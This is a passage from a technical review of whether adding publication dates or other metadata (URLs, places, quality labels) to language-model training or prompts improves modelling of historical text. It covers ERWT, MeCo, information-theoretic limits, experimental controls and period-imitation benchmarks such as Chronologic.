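The two tests closest to practical use involved training each model on labelled examples. One was the test of newspapers' politics mentioned earlier, scored on 3,000 passages. In the other, the models classified sentences from nineteenth-century books by whether they portrayed a machine as alive.

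| Model | Politics, random passages (macro F1) | Politics, passages with political words (macro F1) | Machines (accuracy) | Machines (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DistilBERT | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.826 | 0.752 |
| HMDistilBERT (text-only) | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.831 | 0.741 |
| ERWT | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.848 | 0.769 |
| ERWT-25 | 0.671 | 0.690 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
| ERWT-75 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.837 | 0.756 |
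| PEA | 0.662 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.752 |
| PEA-TM | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.848 | 0.777 |

On random passages, metadata raised the politics score from 0.663 to 0.672 at most. The best model's accuracy rose by half a percentage point, or about 15 of the 3,000 passages. On the passages with political words, all seven metadata models had a lower macro F1 than the text-only model. These results show no reliable benefit from metadata.

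The gain on machines looks larger, from 0.831 to 0.848, but it comes from very few sentences. All the accuracies that Beelen and van Strien report for this test match a whole number of correct answers out of 178. If the test set had 178 sentences, the best metadata models got 151 right and the text-only model got 148, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A third test trained the models to output the year of a passage as a number. Their average errors were between 14.5 and 15.3 years, much worse than the 6 to 9 years ERWT achieved when it filled in a hidden date. They were also no better than the error from always guessing the most common year, as measured in the earlier test. A model that could already date text seems to have lost much of that ability in further training. Beelen and van Strien suspected that settings such as the learning rate had destroyed useful knowledge in the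 politics test, and the same may have happened here. Better settings might reveal a benefit from metadata that these tests missed.

### Learning the period or learning the scans

Continued pretraining on newspapers produced a much larger gain, cutting perplexity on newspapers by a factor of more than ten. But on the machine test, which uses sentences from books of the same century, the model probably classified only one more sentence correctly, and its F1 fell. One might expect a model that had learned a lot about nineteenth-century English to do better.

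This fits Beelen and van Strien's doubt about how much of the gain came from adapting to scanning errors. It isn't strong evidence, because the test was small and recognising a living machine may not require much knowledge of old language. A more direct check would be to score the original and text-only models on hand-corrected versions of the same newspaper passages. If most of the tenfold improvement disappeared, that part must have come from learning to predict errors.

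The same check would help with the year, since part of ERWT's 6% advantage may come from using the date to predict scanning errors. Beelen and van Strien had only the raw OCR, and all their newspapers came from one digitisation project, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the advantage comes from this.

### The authors' verdict and later work

Beelen and van Strien concluded that metadata made models more sensitive to context, but that for classification "the evidence remains mixed and somewhat fragile". They recommended ordinary tokens over special ones and a masking rate of 25%, and thought that combining several kinds of metadata might help with classification. They also argued that adding metadata requires so few resources that even a modest improvement could justify it. This argument is reasonable for a library that already has the dates and plans to continue a model's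 pretraining anyway.

They described the models as probably undertrained and guessed that the differences between them would carry over to larger models with more data. Dhingra and colleagues found that the year helped a large T5 but not the smallest one, which suggests that DistilBERT may have been too small to benefit much. But a larger model can also work out more from the text itself.

Nobody seems to have replicated the ERWT experiments. The University of London's staff page, *Kaspar Beelen*, lists Beelen's publications up to May 2026 but includes neither a journal version of the paper nor a sequel. The one clear case of outside reuse is by the software library Spark NLP, which repackaged ERWT-st in *English erwt_year_southern_sotho DistilBertEmbeddings from Livingwithmachines* (2023). The name presumably mentions Southern Sotho because "st", which here stands for "special token", is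 also that language's code.

The closest later test used a different task, finding names and other entities in historical newspapers. In *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition*, Boros (2026) added the publication year to a model for this task. The French newspapers ran from 1798 to 2018 and the German ones from 1798 to 1950. Boros tried five ways of adding the year, each with two ways of numbering it, and found modest gains. Only one of the ten combinations differed significantly from the model without dates (p = 0.041). If dates had no real effect, ten independent tests would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level.

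The two numbering schemes also suggest how much the scores vary by chance. One numbered each document by its year, and the other by its distance in years from 2025. Both contain the same information, and the model learns a separate vector for each number either way, yet the German scores differed by up to 3 F1 points. Boros attributes this to better generalisation over time, but it could easily be random variation, since each model was trained only once.

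The design also limits what the year could do. The one significant result came from adding a vector for the year after the model had finished processing the text. If $h_i$ is the final vector for word $i$, $g(t)$ is the added vector for year $t$, and the last layer is the usual linear one, the scores for the possible labels are

$$W\bigl(h_i + g(t)\bigr) + b = Wh_i + Wg(t) + b$$

The term $Wg(t)$ is the same for every word in the document, so the year can make the model more likely to label words as places in 1810 than in 1910, but it can't change how the model interprets a particular word. ERWT adds the year before any processing, so the year can affect each word differently, as it did with *his* and *her*.

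Text Machine, a research project whose members include Beelen, has since released a general newspaper model called NewsBERT and five small sets of extra weights, each adapting it to a different period. The project's *NewsBERT_1800-1920* describes the general model as a BERT model further pretrained on newspapers from 1800 to 1920. It mentions no time token and gives no test scores, so there is no evidence yet on whether separate weights for each period work better than putting the year in front of the text.

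## When can a date help, and when does the benefit carry over to new text?

Adding the year improved ERWT's word predictions by a few per cent. Either the method was weak, or the date provided little information beyond what was already in the passage. Information theory helps distinguish these explanations because it gives an upper limit on how much a date can help even a perfect model.

### The limit

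Let $W$ be a word to predict, $X$ the text around it and $T$ the date. A perfect model knows the true probabilities, so its average loss is the entropy of the word, $H(W\mid X)$ without the date and $H(W\mid X,T)$ with it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. The average gain from knowing the date is the difference, known as the conditional mutual information:

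$$I(W;T\mid X) = H(W\mid X) - H(W\mid X,T)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so the word tells the model exactly as much about the date as the date tells it about the word:

$$I(W;T\mid X) = H(T\mid X) - H(T\mid X,W) \le H(T\mid X)$$

The date therefore can't save more bits on a word than the uncertainty about the date that remains after reading the rest of the text. There is also a reason to measure the benefit with logarithmic loss. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, this is the only measure (apart from its scale) that meets the reasonable condition that recoding the outcomes, without losing anything relevant, must not increase the benefit.

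In a hypothetical collection, half the passages come from a king's reign and half from Victoria's. The date affects only one word in each 100-word passage, the *his* or *her* before *Majesty*. The model reads some earlier text from the same issue before each passage, but is scored only on the passage.

| How sure the earlier text makes the model of the reign | Gain on the pronoun | Gain per word | Fall in perplexity |
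|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.0100 bits | 0.69% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.0029 bits | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.0008 bits | 0.06% |

The date lowers perplexity by less than 1%, even with no other clue to the reign. If the earlier text mentions Prince Albert, the date provides almost no benefit.

The gain per word is even smaller in longer passages. If a passage runs to 1,000 words and has ten such pronouns, the date helps a left-to-right model predict only the first, which reveals the reign for the other nine. The date still saves 1 bit in total, or 0.001 bits per word. A masked model can gain nothing once a passage has two of these pronouns, because one can be visible while the model predicts the other.

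For a left-to-right model, the gains on successive words add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(W_i;T\mid W_1,\dots,W_{i-1}) = I(W_1,\dots,W_n;T) \le H(T)$$

In a collection spread evenly over 70 years, the entropy of the year, $H(T)$, is $\log_2 70$, or about 6.1 bits. Providing the year can therefore reduce a perfect model's average loss by at most about 0.1 bits per token on a 64-token passage and 0.006 on a 1,000-token article. Most of the reduction comes early in the text, before the preceding words have made the period clear.

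A library can estimate this limit before it trains anything. A dating model's average loss on the correct year, in bits, is never lower than $H(T\mid X)$, so it is an upper bound on the possible gain per word. This bound will differ between headlines and articles. The date predictor's errors in *Chronologic* vary with date and length, so the benchmark compares each passage only with others of similar date and length.

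### Why real models can gain more

The limit applies to perfect models. A real model also loses some bits because its probabilities are wrong. If $D_{\text{without}}$ and $D_{\text{with}}$ are these extra losses without and with the date, then

$$\text{gain} = I(W;T\mid X) + D_{\text{without}} - D_{\text{with}}$$

A model that is bad at recognising a period from its language has a large $D_{\text{without}}$, so giving it the date can help a lot. But the gain can be negative if the model misuses the date.

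Levchenko's prompts seem to be an extreme case. Cutting perplexity by 58% saves about 1.25 bits per token, or 25 bits over a 20-token sentence. Naming one of ten equally likely centuries could save a perfect model only 3.3 bits over the whole sentence, and also naming one of 100 languages would raise that limit to about 10 bits. Most of the reported effect must therefore come from the small model's weaknesses or from the way the experiment measured perplexity. ERWT's saving of about 5.7 bits per 64-token passage also looks high against a limit of 6.1 bits, although this calculation doesn't strictly apply to masked models.

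A better model may learn to infer the period from the text, which would remove the part of the gain that came from $D_{\text{without}}$, but it cannot remove $I(W;T\mid X)$, because that information isn't in the text. The date should therefore stay useful longest for headlines, captions, catalogue entries and search queries.

### A test with artificial languages

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tests metadata on artificial languages, where the researchers knew exactly what the metadata revealed. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round has two sets of rules, and a coin toss decides which set the whole sentence uses in that round. The five tosses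 give 32 grammars, and the metadata record their results.

They trained a 12-layer left-to-right model in four versions, which received the results of none, one, three or all five tosses. Half of the training sentences had blanks in place of the metadata, so every version had practice without it. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the start of a sentence, with no metadata, and checked whether its continuation was grammatical:

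| Tosses revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With five-symbol prompts, the models trained on three or five tosses almost always failed. With 25 symbols or more, partial metadata improved the score by 2 to 7 points, while full metadata made no clear difference. The harm on short prompts is much better established than the benefit on long ones, since scores on long prompts typically varied by 2 to 3 points.

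To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained probes to recover the coin tosses from the models' internal vectors for five neighbouring symbols. Probes are simple classifiers, and training them doesn't change the model being studied. At the start of a sentence, the probes did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five tosses, but did better on the model trained without metadata. By 50 to 100 symbols, the difference had mostly disappeared.

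Their explanation uses the same two factors as the earlier formula for undated text. Training with metadata teaches a model to predict words given the grammar, $p(y\mid x,m)$, but trains it less to infer the grammar from the text, $p(m\mid x)$. Long prompts make up for this because they make the grammar easy to infer.

Without metadata, all four models predicted real sentences equally well, with losses that differed by no more than 0.0005 at any of the five positions reported. This is surprising because a model that almost never writes a grammatical sentence should normally predict real ones worse too. The method of choosing each next symbol may have contributed to the collapse, so its size might differ in other settings.

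Higuchi and colleagues never trained their models to predict the metadata. Time-masking trains a model to predict the date, so it may avoid some of this damage. If it doesn't, a library using a model trained with dates will benefit most from dates on short texts, but will also get its worst results on short texts without them.

### Source addresses in pretraining

Most recent work on metadata uses web addresses (URLs) rather than dates, and aims to train general models more efficiently. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. They call this method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

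These are the average scores on ten question-answering and reasoning tests for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The tests supplied no URL.

| Pretraining | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No URLs | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No URLs | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| URLs on every document | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| URLs on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
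| MeCo, each site's name replaced by a random code | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo, only the ending, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2 |

MeCo matched ordinary training on 240 billion tokens while using 33% fewer tokens. The final phase is necessary because a model trained only with URLs has no practice without them, as the score of 50.3 shows. Gao and colleagues also found gains for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text, but they trained each model only once.

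The random codes did as well as real names, so the benefit doesn't depend on what the label means. Gao and colleagues conclude that the label helps by grouping related documents. A year also groups documents, but rather loosely, since texts published in 1860 have less in common than pages from one website. A newspaper's title is closer to a website's name.

MeCo is meant to improve models that will be used on modern tasks without metadata, whereas a library working with historical text usually knows the date and can supply it. MeCo also did not improve word prediction. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training on the same amount of text.

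### Which kinds of metadata help?

The saving is hard to reproduce. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found no benefit from MeCo itself, possibly because they used different data and tests. But mixing documents with and without URLs throughout training did help. When each test question came with five worked examples, the model trained this way matched, after 60 billion tokens, an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without the examples, its final score was 46.9, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' finding that metadata-trained models need longer prompts.

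A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label:

| Label in front of each document | Number of possible labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Full URL | Nearly one per page | 47.7 |
| Quality score, coarse | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine | About 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
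| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 1 | 47.1 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that a label must be fine-grained to help. Fine-grained must mean more than having many values, because 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format didn't. This makes it hard to predict how well a date label with a hundred or so different years would work.

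The five identical tokens carried no information about the document, yet they produced over a third of the gain from URLs. Any experiment with dates should include a meaningless prefix like this one. The scores above 46.7 are averages of three training runs and most of the others come from single runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Combining URLs with fine quality scores gave no extra benefit by the end of training, so a library shouldn't assume that the benefits of including the year, title, place and politics will add up. Full URLs reduced the training loss partly because they often contain words from the page's title, which the model can copy. A year can help in the same way. Newspapers print their own dates, so putting "1860" in front of a passage makes "January 12, 1860" easier to predict, even if the model has learned nothing more about the period.

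Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label at the end, so that the model had to predict it from the text. With free-worded topics as the label, the model scored 47.3, the same as when the topics came first. This gives some support to the idea behind time-masking, that it is useful to train a model to predict a document's metadata. But predicting the fine-grained quality score barely helped (46.8), and they suspect that the model focused too much on that task.

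Developers now use metadata in large models too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents began with labels such as content type, language, subject area and source. The model was trained to predict both the labels and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then only the text. The report's examples of labels don't include the date, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained without labels.

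### The closest parallel to dates

A place, like a date, can change the right answer to a question. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news, with and without each article's URL, country and continent. They then asked the models questions such as which agency publishes the census, and told them which country each question was about.

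Mukherjee and colleagues paired two countries' answers to a question and measured how often a model ranked the correct one higher whichever of the two countries the question named. The 3-billion-parameter model did this for 21.4% of pairs when trained without metadata and 24.1% when trained with it. For models with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Most of the ability therefore came from stating the country in the question, and training with metadata added only 2 or 3 points. They suggest applying the same design to publication dates.

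In another experiment, leaving any one continent out of the training text raised perplexity on news from that continent, even when the model was given a label showing where the news came from. A label can help a model organise what it learned from its training text, but it can't supply facts or vocabulary missing from that text.

### Missing dates

*MAPLE* gives a useful measure of what happens when a model expects metadata and doesn't get it. These are perplexities on the same 1,000 articles, for two models with 1 billion parameters:

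| | Tested with metadata | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with metadata | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Trained without | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The metadata-trained model did best with metadata and worst without. Compared with ordinary training and testing, it gained about 0.096 bits per token in the first case and lost 0.068 in the second. If a share $m$ of documents has no metadata, it breaks even when

$$0.096\,(1-m) = 0.068\,m$$

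or $m \approx 0.59$. A collection in which most items lack metadata would do better with the ordinary model. The balance for dates could be quite different, since country and continent labels alone helped less than URLs did. Leaving metadata off some of the training documents should also reduce the penalty.

Without a date, a model also tends to default to the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred the current year from how 13 models used verb tenses, and found that it was on average within a year of the end of their training data. However, the models often best predicted text from an earlier period. OLMo2-1B, with data up to December 2023, used tenses as if it were 2023 but best predicted text from October 2018. Leaving out the date of a Victorian letter can therefore bias a model towards the present, though the letter's own language may partly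 correct this bias.

### Wrong dates

A wrong date can do more harm than a missing one. In the earlier example of a collection divided between two reigns, suppose a model gives 99% probability to the pronoun that matches the stated date. Its loss on the pronoun is 0.01 bits if the date is right and $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits, if the date is from the wrong reign, compared with 1 bit without a date. If more than about 15% of the dates point to the wrong reign, the model would do better without them.

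That calculation assumes the model treats every date as correct. If dates were wrong as often in training as in use, the model could learn to be less confident. With 15% of dates wrong in both, an ideal model would give the matching pronoun a probability of 85%, and its average loss would be 0.61 bits, still better than with no date. Training on dates as unreliable as those in the real catalogue is therefore safer than training only on carefully checked ones.

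Reprints are an obvious source of dating errors, since a catalogue may list an 1890 edition of an 1840 novel under 1890. Crawl dates are worse, and would be a poor way to teach a model how people wrote in a given year. They were good enough for *TiMoE*, which only had to keep later knowledge out of earlier periods, because a page can't be newer than its crawl date.

Misleading metadata also hurt MeCo models. On a commonsense test without worked examples, the score was 54.7 with no web address in front of each question, 60.9 when Gao and colleagues added a trivia site's address, and 53.6 when they added the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

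An older experiment deliberately used false dates. *Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023) describes an entry to LongEval, a competition that measured how well sentiment classifiers handled tweets written after their training data. Ninalga trained a "teacher" model on human-labelled tweets, each with its year in front. The teacher then labelled other tweets, each with its year replaced by a random one from 2013 to 2021, and Ninalga trained a "student" model on those labels. This was meant to teach the student how a change of year alone should affect the sentiment label.

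The table gives F1 scores on tweets from the training period and from two later periods:

| Training | Same period | A little later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.727 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Teacher's labels, true years | 0.721 | 0.675 | 0.692 |
| The same, then human labels | 0.736 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Teacher's labels, random years | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| The same, then human labels | 0.721 | 0.683 | 0.672 |

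The full method with random years did best on text from a little later, by less than 0.01, while true years did best in the most distant period. The entry came second in the competition, but this comparison doesn't include a version without dates, so it can't show whether the year helped at all. In one of Ninalga's examples, a small shift in the score was enough to change the label. The model's score for the 2018 tweet "I really do enjoy being single" fell from 0.510 with the true year to 0.495 with 2023, which changed the label from positive to negative.

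### Years with little or no training text

If a year never occurred in training, an ordinary token is safer than a special one because it already has links to other years. Unlike the continents in *MAPLE*, years are also ordered, so a model that has seen plenty of text from 1846 and 1848 can reasonably treat 1847 as falling between them, as the curve formed by TLM-1's time tokens suggests. A gap of 40 years is harder to fill, and a year before the earliest training text has neighbours on only one side.

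Years with only a little text cause a different problem. The limit derived above assumes that the model knows the true probabilities for each year, but it has to learn them from examples. As a rule of thumb, estimating the probabilities of $k$ alternatives from $n$ examples adds a loss of about

$$\frac{k-1}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

per prediction. For a choice between *his* and *her*, five examples from one year would add about 0.14 bits. Treating that year separately would be worthwhile if the date is worth 0.29 bits, as in the second row of the earlier table, but not if it is worth 0.08. Real models share what they learn between years, which lowers the cost. A library can reduce it further by using decades instead of years where its collection is thin.

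### When the year stands in for something else

A year can improve predictions without teaching a model anything about the period. Let $Z$ be the newspaper's title. A model that has the year but not the title learns

$$p(w\mid x,t) = \sum_z p(z\mid x,t)\,p(w\mid x,t,z)$$

The factor $p(z\mid x,t)$ describes which papers the library happened to digitise for each year. If nearly all of its text from 1845 comes from *The Sun*, the model will partly treat the 1845 token as a label for that paper. This helps on other passages from the same collection, but on a Liverpool paper from 1845 it would push the model towards a London paper's phrases and subjects. Similarly, if $Z$ is scan quality, a model could learn to associate the 1820s with bad scans, and the date would then mislead it on a clean transcription of an 1820s diary.

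To separate the two, researchers can compare a model that has only the title with one that has both:

$$I(W;T,Z\mid X) = I(W;Z\mid X) + I(W;T\mid X,Z)$$

The last term is what the year adds once the title is known. This gain is more likely to carry over to newspapers outside the collection, but it may still include some digitisation effects, because scans of a single title can also vary over time.

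### What a proper test needs

A random sample of passages from the same newspapers, which is how Beelen and van Strien tested ERWT, can't reveal these problems. The following controls would:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Keep whole titles out of training | Whether the year has come to stand for particular newspapers |
| Keep whole years out, both between training years and beyond them | Whether the model can use a year it has never seen |
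| Shuffle the dates in training, keeping the prefix | Whether the benefit comes from the dates or just from having a prefix |
| Test each passage with its right date, a wrong date and no date | Whether the model uses the date, and what errors and omissions cost |
| Compare raw OCR with corrected text of the same pages | Whether the date mainly helps to predict scanning errors |
| Remove years printed in the passage | Whether the model is copying the date |
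| Train every version several times | Whether the difference exceeds chance variation |

Dates should be shuffled within each newspaper where possible. Shuffling them across newspapers also breaks the link between year and newspaper, so a model that had learned only that link would seem to have learned about time.

Training each version several times matters because the expected effects are small. Suppose that retraining with a different random starting point typically changes perplexity by 0.5%. The difference between one run of each version would then typically vary by 0.7%, as much as the benefit of the date in the two-reigns example. Averaging ten runs of each version would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.2%.

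It would also help to score date-dependent words separately, such as the pronoun before *Majesty*, titles of office and words with changed meanings, because an average over all tokens largely hides them. Researchers should choose these words before they see the results, since picking the words that improved would make almost any model look good.

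## Is it enough to tell a present-day large model the date?

The easiest way to give a model the date is to put it in the prompt. This needs no training and works with commercial models whose weights users can't change. The test with seventeenth-century Italian lacked controls, but it suggested that such a prompt can make old text much easier to predict.

A date in a prompt works differently from a date in front of each training passage. ERWT's training adjusted the model's weights until the token for 1860 went with the language of 1860. A prompt leaves the weights alone, so it can only select among associations that the model already has. Those associations come from text that mentions dates for all sorts of reasons, and a web page that mentions 1860 is probably about that year more often than from it. If the model treats a share $\pi$ of such text as period writing, its prediction for a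 word is roughly

$$p(w\mid x,\text{“1860”}) = \pi\,p(w\mid x,\text{written in 1860}) + (1-\pi)\,p(w\mid x,\text{written later about 1860})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that writers in 1860 used some phrase 100 times as often as modern writers do, and that $\pi = 0.1$. The model would then use the phrase at only about 11% of the 1860 rate. A more specific prompt can raise $\pi$, but it can't improve the first probability on the right if the model has learned little from text of that year. Better models can improve both, so results depend heavily on the model tested.

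### Prompting and fine-tuning GPT-4o

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. The prompt stated the year and asked for the same style. One version of the prompt included a single example from the period, and another included twenty.

A RoBERTa model trained to date American English then estimated when each continuation was written. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of these estimates and the distribution for real text, which is 0 when the two match.

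| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880–1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

The estimated dates for GPT-4o's passages peaked in the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning apparently solved the problem, but the judge looked only for signs of a passage's date, so a passage could pass and still contain modern ideas.

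Underwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with human readers. They chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently a century ago, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned five versions of GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, so that no version had to answer a question it was trained on.

Three experts judged whether answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned models. The experts found the task hard and didn't rate any real passages, so it is unclear how far 80% falls short of what real passages would score.

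The next test included that baseline. New experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a period source:

| Source | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

When experts chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they chose the real passage 65% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, that figure would have been about 50%. The imitation is still decent for a training cost of $29.50. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require pretraining on period text.

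### Selecting facts and ignoring later ones

Prompts work better when the model only has to choose between facts it has stored. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA 2, whose training data runs up to September 2022, on questions whose answers had changed several times since 2000. When the prompt gave no date, the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019.

| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | F1 against 2022 answers | F1 against the best-matching year's answer |
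|---|---|---|
| No date | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with the year and five examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The second column of scores barely moved, so neither method gave the model much new knowledge. Both changed which stored answer it gave, and the prompt did so almost as well as the training. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times its original level. But the facts tested are recent ones from Wikipedia, and a model has probably stored far fewer about 1860.

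Ignoring later knowledge is harder. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70% of questions about words with newer meanings, such as *TikTok*, but for only 19% of questions where the later event mattered indirectly. For example, if asked with a 2018 cutoff when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, the right answer would be 2020, but the models tended to use their knowledge of the pandemic and answer 2021. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 70%.

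Better wording also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before it. The model could date every event correctly, so it had the information it needed to answer "no". A plain instruction succeeded 72% of the time. When the model first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates, the rate rose to 89.5%, which still leaves about one failure in ten on a simple yes-or-no question.

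Later knowledge can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and scored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If a model could ignore what it had learned, it would do no better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Telling the models to ignore later information closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of events.

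Harder questions could explain some of the remaining gap. But when two models answered the same set of questions from late 2024, the one that could have seen the outcomes scored 0.136 and the one that couldn't scored 0.204 (lower is better). The gap was also larger for reasoning models than for others (0.097 against 0.067), although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. A historian who asks a model to estimate, as of 1913, the chance of a European war should therefore expect the model's knowledge of 1914 to influence the estimate, even if its written reasoning contains no reference to 1914.

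### The year a model states and the year it implies

A model can also state the right year while writing as if it were a different year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* put a current year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The researchers then asked each model for the year, and separately inferred the year from the model's verb tenses. If a model continues "In 1950 there" with *was*, it is treating 1950 as the past. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250.

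| Model | Stated year correct | Year implied by tenses correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

OLMo2's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever date the prompt gave. If told that it was 1905, the model would usually state 1905 but still treat 1950 as past. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. However, all these models are much smaller than the leading systems, and counting only exact matches hides near misses.

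Changing the weights didn't fully solve the problem either. When the researchers moved every year in OLMo2's instruction-training data back by 35, the model gave the current year as 1988, but its tenses implied 2020. When they directly edited the links between years and tenses instead, its tenses implied 1988, but it gave the year as 2023. The year a model gives is therefore a poor guide to whether it will write from that year's point of view.

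A model given a date can also draw on too broad a period. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Levchenko had eleven models transcribe 1,030 page images from Russian books of 1750–1800. The models replaced old letters with modern ones, as one would expect, but some also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed by 1710.

Prompts in Russian that described the period's type helped the models keep more of the correct old letters. Medieval insertions fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as a single style and need dates in training to tell its periods apart. The errors fit that explanation, but Levchenko didn't train a model with dates to test it.

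### A benchmark for 1831–1930

Underwood also led the work on *Chronologic*, which tests much newer models. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, chosen to avoid famous authors. When the researchers asked four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, none got any right in 240 attempts, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results.

| Group | Questions | Typical task |
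|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 359 | Supply a missing phrase or sentence |
| Generation | 273 | Write a passage or a line of dialogue that fits a given source |
| Knowledge | 234 | Give a fact, solve a textbook problem, or recognise that nobody could have known the answer yet |

Every question comes with a metadata frame, a short description of the source. One frame describes a 1922 history of education in India by Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist. The question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education there. Basu's answer was that Indians had introduced it before Macaulay wrote about it. One wrong answer, from an 1882 British government report, credits Macaulay. A date alone wouldn't settle which answer fits, because both views were in print in the same era.

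#### Scoring by probability

The first scoring method requires access to a model's probabilities. It checks whether the model gives the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. The first three columns show how often it does, as a percentage:

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
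| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, trained further on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 0.1607 |
| Talkie web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model trained only on period text, scores best in every column. Talkie web is the same size but was trained on modern web text, and its cloze score is less than half of Talkie's. Training the small Qwen model on just 119 volumes raised its cloze score from 8.6 to 36.2, far above that of a model ten times its size. A library with a modest collection could train an open model in the same way.

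The Brier scores are less encouraging. A model that gave each of five options the same probability would score 0.16 if the score is averaged over the options, so even Talkie's probabilities were probably not much more useful than equal guesses.

#### Scoring what the model writes

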